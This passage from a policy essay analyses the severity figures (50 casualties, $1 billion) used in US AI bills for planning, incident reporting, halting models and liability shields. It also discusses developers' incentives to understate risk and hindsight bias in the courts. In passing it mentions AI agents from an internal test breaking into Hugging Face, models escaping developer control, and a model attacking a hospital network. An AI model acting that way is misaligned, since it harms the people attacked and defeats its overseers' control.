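A sharp threshold gives people near it a strong reason to influence the number. The Chinese government set provinces yearly targets for accidental deaths, and the economist Raymond Fisman studied how provincial leaders responded. He told the American Economic Association that many provinces ended the year with reported deaths exactly at the target or just below it. If the target was 1,300 deaths, leaders made sure to report 1,300 and not 1,301. Figures up to the third quarter of each year did not show this pattern.

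Officials may have prevented some deaths late in the year, such as by closing dangerous mines. But nobody can control accidents precisely enough to stop the count at a target, so officials probably adjusted some of the records too. They had something to lose from a high count, so having a government count the deaths does not guarantee an accurate count.

A developer near the AI threshold could use similar methods after an incident. It could describe one five-week attack as 400 separate break-ins, put a low value on the data destroyed, or keep investigating to put off concluding that a reportable incident has occurred. Developers have an especially strong reason to delay in New York, where the 72-hour deadline can start when the developer reaches that conclusion.

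These methods are harder to use when the parties have opposing interests. After the World Trade Center attacks, Silverstein and his insurers each paid lawyers to test the other side's account. Firms that suffer a cyberattack likewise have repair bills and a reason to present them as evidence.

A risk assessment has no such opponent, and small choices can compound. Suppose a developer estimates the chance of an attack by multiplying the probabilities of five steps. If its staff choose a value 20% lower at every step, each choice may look defensible, but the final estimate falls by about two thirds.

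Narrowing the scenarios is even harder to detect. Analysts might model an attack on one hospital that endangers 30 patients and never consider an attack on the software company that supplies 50 hospitals, yet every number they publish could be accurate. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance.

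For now, developers gain little from such tactics, because the planning duties are light. They would gain much more if an estimate above the threshold could block a release. Nobody can test for these tactics as Fisman did, because developers don't publish their probability estimates. Even if they did, a dozen companies would produce too few to show a clear pattern.

### Would a gradual rule be better?

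The law professor Adam Kolber argues that many legal thresholds are too abrupt. In *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2021), he calls a law "smooth" if a gradual change in the input leads to a gradual change in the output, and "bumpy" if a gradual change sometimes has no effect and sometimes has a dramatic one. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016) compares a smooth law to a dimmer switch. The AI statutes are bumpy because the 51st foreseeable casualty can bring a risk under the planning duty, while the next 5,000 don't affect whether the risk meets the definition.

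Kolber is mainly concerned with the consequences of mistakes. If legislators put a line slightly in the wrong place, a bumpy law can produce a very wrong result for anybody near the line, while a smooth law produces a slightly wrong one.

He also argues that legal decision-makers often lack the information to draw a line well. To divide 100 women, lined up by height, into tall and not tall, you would need to know what the division was for. Jurors have the same difficulty when they decide whether an injury was serious enough to make an assault "aggravated", because courts don't normally tell them what sentence would follow.

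This criticism fits the AI figures quite well, since California explained neither its choice of 50 nor what counts as a serious injury. Kolber's warning about precedents from other jurisdictions is also relevant. If one family "grounds" its children for a day and another does so for a month, the first family's rules are a poor guide for the second. New York took its figure from a state with lower maximum fines. The problem is worse for figures from disaster relief or terrorism insurance, where crossing the threshold leads to a payment.

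Defenders of sharp thresholds usually reply that they are easy to apply and limit discretion. An official who needs to know only whether damage exceeds $1 billion can stop counting once it does, whereas a fine proportional to the damage would require a full total and invite arguments over every item. A clear line also makes it harder for a regulator to quietly go easier on a favoured company. And some duties, such as publishing a framework, can't be scaled to the amount of damage, though a legislature can add duties in stages, as the Seveso Directive does with its two tiers of chemical sites.

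Smooth rules also have a problem when they depend on a forecast. If a developer's duties rose in proportion to the risk it estimated, an estimate ten times too low would cut those duties by 90%. Under a sharp threshold, the same mistake would matter only if it moved the estimate across the line. A smooth rule removes the extra incentive to land just below a line, but it gives developers a reason to understate risk at every level. Kolber's case for smooth rules is strongest where crossing the line has severe consequences and the input is easy to measure accurately, as with a count of victims. It is weaker for a planning duty based on a developer's own estimate.

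### Judging a forecast after the disaster

After a disaster, a court may have to decide whether the risk was foreseeable, even though it already knows the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how much this knowledge affects people's judgement in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*.

In one experiment, 76 Stanford students listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about an imaginary drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ an operator through the winter to raise the bridge if debris threatened to block the river. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth the cost if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

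Some students heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood. The others heard almost the same evidence at a trial. In their version, the city had not hired an operator, a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge in its first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery had sued. The judge told these students to consider only what the city could have known when it decided.

At the hearing, 6 of 25 students (24%) would have hired the operator. At the trial, 29 of 51 (57%) held the city liable for not hiring one. The trial group also gave higher estimates of the yearly chance of a flood. For about half of that group, the judge added a warning about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. These instructions made almost no difference. Of the 25 students who received them, 14 held the city liable, compared with 15 of the 26 who didn't.

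The experiment was small, and the students decided alone, whereas jurors deliberate. Nobody told them that the bakery had the burden of proof. They may also have decided who should win and then chosen a probability to match. Students who held the city liable gave an average estimate of about 18%, not much above the 16% average among those who would have hired an operator in advance. But Bigus and Georgiou cite later studies in which people who knew about a bad outcome also judged it more foreseeable and the defendant more negligent.

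Two biases could produce this result. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias, which makes a bad outcome seem more predictable than it was, from outcome bias, a tendency to assume that people who cause accidents were careless. Both can affect a court deciding whether a risk was foreseeable.

Still, it can be reasonable to learn from the outcome. According to the law review article *Hindsight Evidence*, courts have failed to consider systematically whether an outcome is evidence of how likely it was beforehand. Suppose experts thought it equally likely that a model's yearly chance of causing a disaster was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If the disaster then happens in the first year, they should be about 99% confident in the higher figure. But foreseeability depends on whether the developer could have known the risk before the release, and the disaster gives the court little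 evidence of that.

The students had an exact cutoff of 10%, and knowing about the flood still changed their decisions, so writing a probability into SB 53 wouldn't remove hindsight bias. "Foreseeable and material" gives a court no cutoff, and reasonable estimates of AI risk can differ by a factor of ten or more. Hindsight can therefore easily affect a court's decision, perhaps more than it affected the students', though Kamin and Rachlinski didn't test probabilities as small as 1 in 10,000.

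A developer also couldn't defend itself by showing that its competitors had overlooked the same risk. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 US case in which the court found that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care by not having a working radio receiver on board, even though tugboats commonly lacked one.

The prospect of a harsh court could partly offset the temptation to give low estimates. Kamin and Rachlinski expect companies to respond to hindsight bias by spending more on precautions than their costs and benefits justify. That incentive is weak when the harm would far exceed what a developer could pay, which is when extra care would be most valuable. The prospect of a harsh court could also discourage candour. In the bridge case, the bakery's evidence included a city commission memo that described the flood risk and suggested considering a winter operator. Company lawyers who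 study such cases might advise staff not to write down unlikely disasters, even though a planning duty depends on staff recording them.

Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide on negligence without knowing the outcome, but it would be hard to find jurors who hadn't heard of an attack that killed 60 people. A state could instead collect judgements in advance. Developers could file their estimates confidentially before a release, along with the scenarios they had dismissed, and independent reviewers could record whether they found the estimates reasonable. The reviewers might share the developer's blind spots, but they would have judged without knowing the outcome.

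## Can one figure serve for planning, reporting, halting a model and limiting liability?

In 2026, American legislators and AI companies proposed two further uses for severity figures like those in the state AI laws. Two federal proposals would let the government stop a model that threatens harm above the figure, and an Illinois bill would excuse a developer from paying damages for such harm. If a figure used for planning is slightly wrong, developers write a few plans too many or too few, but the same mistake in a power to halt models or a rule on damages could cost a company, or the people its model has injured, billions of dollars.

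### Halting a model

The FRONTIER Act uses the figure to define the risks a large developer must plan for, much as the state laws do. The July text from the U.S. House defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents such a risk, the Secretary may suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use.

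Planning and halting therefore share a figure, and differ only in that halting requires the risk to be "present or impending". Read literally, that condition may exclude little, because a risk can be present long before anybody gets hurt. If a developer's assessment finds a material chance that a released model will help somebody make a nerve agent within five years, the risk exists today, even though the attack may be years away. On that reading, the Secretary could halt almost any model for which the developer has to plan. A court would more likely require the harm itself to be close, because otherwise "imminent" would add nothing.

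The July text also covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with a "cyber weapon", which California's SB 53 leaves out. The Secretary might therefore be able to act when a criminal gang uses a model to write malware, though the bill doesn't define a cyber weapon.

A developer would have several protections, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The Secretary must normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger is too urgent. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for failing to publish a framework or report an incident. Wilful defiance would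 also be a crime.

The bill also uses the figure in its rules for outside verifiers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Smaller developers wouldn't have to hire a verifier, so nobody would have an equivalent duty to report such a risk from their models.

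Anthropic's draft bill uses the same figure for a narrower power. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above that figure, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relies on a Politico report. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge, and no other federal body could suspend a model.

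The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. On that description, if a model was about to help somebody release nerve gas in a city, the government couldn't use the power, however many people were in danger, unless the model had also escaped control or the plan involved a cyberattack. The FRONTIER bill would cover the same attack, so two bills with the same figure can apply to different disasters.

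Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading AI companies had gone, but considered it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Both judgements seem right. The draft would give the government binding power to stop Anthropic's own products, but it covers fewer kinds of harm and requires the government to go to court first. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the proposal would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments".

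Other proposals may not use the figure at all. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the bill would define "catastrophic" with a number.

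The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Coverage depends on money spent and earned, not harm. Training must have cost more than $100 million, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). An official can check these proxies in a company's accounts, but they show only that a system is large, not that it is about to hurt anyone.

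None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. The House sent the FRONTIER bill to two committees on 23 July, the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Rep. Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. She released a new summary on 19 November but had not published the full text by 29 November, so the definitions could still change. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to push for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain with a Republican in the White House.

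### Reporting incidents that harm nobody

The July version of the FRONTIER bill mostly abandons the figure for reporting. A developer would have to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was harmed. The bill keeps California's rule on deception and its ambiguous rule on harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The figure matters directly only for the rule on harm.

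Under these rules, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the break-in at Hugging Face wasn't reportable. It could still have disputed whether it had lost control of its agents, because the bill doesn't define that phrase either, but nobody would have needed to find an injured person or value the damage. Members of the public could also send reports, so an engineer at the company under attack could tell the government what she had seen without waiting for the developer.

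The Kill Switch Act does not use a casualty count, but it would still miss such a case because it covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to other people. OpenAI's agents started from an internal test of an unreleased model.

According to Politico, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, Trahan's new version would expand incident reporting further. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The government would then hear about more, even if the figure of 50 stayed the same.

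### A liability shield that starts at 100 people

A law can also use a severity figure to protect a developer. Illinois SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, uses the term "critical harm" for an outcome in which at least 100 people die or suffer serious injuries, or in which damage to rights in property reaches $1 billion. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human control in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

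A developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it met three conditions set out by the Illinois General Assembly:

- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- it published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- it published a transparency report when it released the model.

The developer writes its own protocol. It can skip both documents if it doesn't reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

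The shield covers only critical harms, so ordinary liability still applies to smaller ones. Suppose a developer has met the bill's conditions on documents, and its model, acting alone, attacks a hospital network. Suppose also that a court would normally award $2 million for each person the attack kills or seriously injures.

| People killed or seriously injured | Developer was careless | Developer was reckless |
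|---|---|---|
| 99 | $198 million | $198 million |
| 100 | Nothing | $200 million |
| 1,000 | Nothing | $2 billion |

If the developer was careless, a hundredth victim reduces what it owes by $198 million, because the families of the other 99 lose their claims.

The shield can also discourage safeguards. Suppose the developer could install a monitor that would stop the attack early, reducing the number of people harmed from 150 to 90. The developer would owe $180 million with the monitor and nothing without it, so a company that cared only about damages would leave it out. A developer that knew about the monitor and rejected it for that reason would probably look reckless, and most companies would also worry about their reputations, but the law shouldn't depend on developers ignoring an incentive it creates.

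Developers gain from splitting losses into many incidents under the state planning laws, but under SB 3444 they would gain from combining them. The bill's definition of critical harm doesn't mention "a single incident", so a developer could argue that ten attacks with 10 victims each add up to a critical harm, which would end its liability for all ten. The text doesn't rule out that argument, though a court might well reject it because the bill is about extreme events.

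It is also unclear whether the bill bars claims for smaller losses in the same disaster. The definition covers the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. It doesn't mention minor injuries, and it covers property damage only when the total reaches $1 billion. Read literally, the bill would bar a claim by the family of someone who died but let a survivor with a sprained wrist sue the developer. The owner of a burnt warehouse could also sue if total property damage was below $1 billion.

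Older laws often treat large accidents in the opposite way to SB 3444. The Price-Anderson Act takes defences away from the operator after an extraordinary nuclear accident, whereas SB 3444 would give the developer a new one. The bill also provides no public money for people who lose their claims, unlike the federal rules for rocket launches.

#### OpenAI's case and the objections

Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that OpenAI backed the bill and said it would reduce "the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems" while letting people and businesses use them. A reasonable argument for the bill is that California's maximum fine of $1 million gives a large developer little financial reason to follow its own safety plan, and the developer would have a much stronger reason if following the plan could save it from a $5 billion judgment.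 A shield for the very largest disasters would also weaken deterrence less than it first seems, because no company could pay for them in full anyway.

But SB 3444's protection starts at $1 billion. A developer with $20 billion available would lose its main financial reason to prevent a $5 billion attack, even though it could pay for all the damage. Rewarding developers for following a protocol also does little for the public if the protocol is weak. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called the protocol "a very weak requirement" in exchange for near total protection. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that intention and recklessness are not the usual standards for highly dangerous activities, where a company is typically liable whatever its state of mind.

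The exception for recklessness would give developers another reason not to write risks down. If a developer's staff record that a model has a serious chance of helping with a massacre, and the developer releases it anyway, victims will cite the document to argue that the liability shield doesn't apply. An Illinois shield could therefore weaken the assessments developers write for California.

Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That slightly overstates its effect, because the bill leaves liability in place for smaller harms and for reckless conduct. Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which would create a reporting system for catastrophic risks, which Munis describes as incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. SB 3261 would also make a developer liable if its model caused severe emotional distress, bodily injury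 or death to one child. A single bill can therefore set a high numeric threshold for reporting and none for liability.

Experts told Munis in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which imposes planning and reporting duties. Even if Illinois also adopted SB 3444's liability shield, it might not last, because the bill would stop applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for developers. The FRONTIER Act would probably impose such requirements.

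### What it costs to act

A figure suits a purpose if the harm above it is bad enough to justify what the law then requires. The costs in this example are invented, but the differences between them are realistic enough to show the problem. Suppose suspending a leading model for 90 days costs $2 billion, mostly because customers can't do their work. If the model would otherwise be certain to cause a $1 billion loss, the suspension costs more than it saves. If the model has a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the expected loss is $2 billion, the same as the cost of the suspension.

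In general, acting is worthwhile if the loss, multiplied by the chance that the action averts it, exceeds the cost of acting. A report that takes $50,000 of staff time therefore needs to avert a much smaller expected loss than a suspension does. Planning for one more kind of attack might cost $10 million.

| Action | Cost | Smallest loss that justifies it, at a 1 in 100 chance of averting the loss | Chance needed if the loss is $1 trillion |
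|---|---|---|---|
| Report an incident | $50,000 | $5 million | 1 in 20 million |
| Plan for one more kind of attack | $10 million | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Suspend a model | $2 billion | $200 billion | 1 in 500 |

The best figure for a suspension here is 40,000 times the best figure for a report. The $1 billion figure for planning follows from an invented cost, so it does not support the figure in the statutes. Reports cost so little that it makes sense to require them even for incidents that harm nobody. If developers filed 200 such reports a year, they would spend $10 million in total. The reports would pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by one percentage point, though officials would also need time to read them.

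The word "imminent" makes the figure even less suitable for deciding suspensions. A model that will almost certainly do $1.1 billion of damage next week poses an imminent risk above the threshold, but in this example suspending it would cost more than the damage. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss within the next few years, the expected loss is five times the cost of suspension, but a court might not call that loss imminent. Under the literal reading of the FRONTIER bill, the Secretary could act against the second model because its risk is already present. That reading makes the halting power very broad, but it also lets the Secretary suspend models when doing so is most valuable.

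Acting only once harm is imminent can also be too late. If a developer lets people download a model's weights, suspending the model later won't retrieve the copies. The best time to intervene may be before the release, when nobody can yet say who will misuse the model or when. That is a reason to let an official require more tests or delay the release on weaker evidence than a long suspension would need.

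#### Deaths and smaller restrictions

The casualty figure is easier to defend as a reason for a halt than the damage figure. The Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $13.7 million, so a suspension that costs $2 billion would have to prevent about 146 deaths to break even, nearly three times the 51 needed to exceed the statutory figure. But that value suits small risks better than a case in which an official knows that a particular model is about to cause 51 deaths. Few of us would want the Secretary to let those people die so that other companies could keep using the model.

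A halt could also cost less than $2 billion, because the FRONTIER bill lets the Secretary restrict a model instead of suspending it. If turning off one feature cost $20 million, a 2% chance of averting a $1 billion loss would justify it. The Secretary could start with a cheap restriction and go further only if it didn't work. Society may also lose less than the developer does, because customers may switch to a rival's model. But a suspension is useful only if somebody can reduce the danger while it lasts. If the developer has an even chance of doing so, the chance of a $1 trillion loss would need to be 0.4%, rather than 0.2%, to justify the $2 billion.

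The size of the penalty should also reflect these costs. A developer that defied a 90-day order could owe up to $900 million for a single continuing violation, less than half the cost of the halt in the example. If the developer bore that cost, the fine alone wouldn't make it obey, and compliance would also depend on the threat of prosecution.

This calculation doesn't work for liability, because damages move a loss from the victims to the developer without changing its size. Liability mainly matters for which losses the developer will take care to prevent. If there has to be a shield, it weakens that incentive least when it starts near the most the developer could pay. That would be $20 billion for one company and perhaps $600 million for another, so no single sum is right even for liability.

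### Reasons to keep one figure

There are still good reasons to use one figure, most obviously simplicity. A developer that has assessed which of its models could harm more than 50 people has already done much of the work that a verifier, a judge or the Secretary would need. With four definitions, its staff would have to sort the same scenarios four times, and a small company might confuse the definitions. Congress may also take up several of these duties together. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting, a power to halt dangerous models and liability rules.

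A figure that is too low for halting models also does limited harm if the official can decline to use the power. Under the FRONTIER bill the Secretary may issue an order but doesn't have to. If a suspension would cost twice as much as the damage it prevented, a sensible Secretary would choose a cheaper restriction or do nothing. The figure then only rules out halts for smaller dangers, and the Secretary judges whether larger ones justify a halt. SB 3444 lacks this safeguard, because its liability shield would apply automatically once the harm reached the figure and the developer met the conditions.

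The FRONTIER bill already contains a test that could guide this judgement. It requires the largest developers' verifiers to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering both probability and magnitude. But the sponsors' summary of the emergency power mentions only a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Requiring the Secretary to explain why the danger justifies the losses an order would cause would address much of the problem without a second figure. The Secretary would have to be able to act on rough estimates, because otherwise a developer could keep a dangerous model running for weeks by disputing the numbers.

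The FRONTIER bill, Anthropic's draft and the state laws share a figure, but this agreement has limited value because they list different kinds of conduct, and a developer would still have to check each list. The July version of the FRONTIER bill would have made the rules more uniform by stopping states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. If the final text leaves stronger state laws in force, as Broadband Breakfast expects from Trahan's rewrite, a state could presumably choose a threshold of 10 people, and developers would then have to work with two figures.

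#### A limit on the government

A fixed figure also limits what the government can do to a company it dislikes. In June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reported. Congress had passed no frontier AI law, so no such law specified how much harm had to be at stake. Whatever the merits of that decision, Anthropic couldn't argue in court that the danger fell short of 51 casualties or $1 billion. Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER bill would both let developers make that argument, and would stop officials from using other federal powers to halt a model over the risks the proposals cover.

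The figure probably protects developers less than this suggests. Estimates of AI risk are so uncertain that an official who wanted to stop one of the most capable models could usually find a scenario with 51 victims, and a judge would struggle to prove the official wrong. The list of harmful conduct is a firmer limit because it doesn't cover offensive jokes or unwelcome political answers. The deadlines, the written reasons and the requirement that the government justify its order don't depend on the figure either. Congress could keep all of these protections and set the figure for a full suspension at $10 billion, or allow a less burdensome restriction at $100 million.

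When duties share a definition, a decision about one also affects the others. Suppose a developer challenges a suspension, and the judge rules that 400 linked break-ins are not "a single incident" because she is reluctant to shut down a business on weak evidence. Every developer could then leave such attacks out of its plans, even though including them would have taken little effort. Similarly, if a legislature wanted developers to plan for accidents that harm 20 people, it would have to lower the shared figure, which would also let the government halt models over much smaller dangers.

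Under the July text, only Congress could separate the two. The bill lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, and requires a review of them at least every two years. It does not let anyone in the department change the figures of 50 people or $1 billion.
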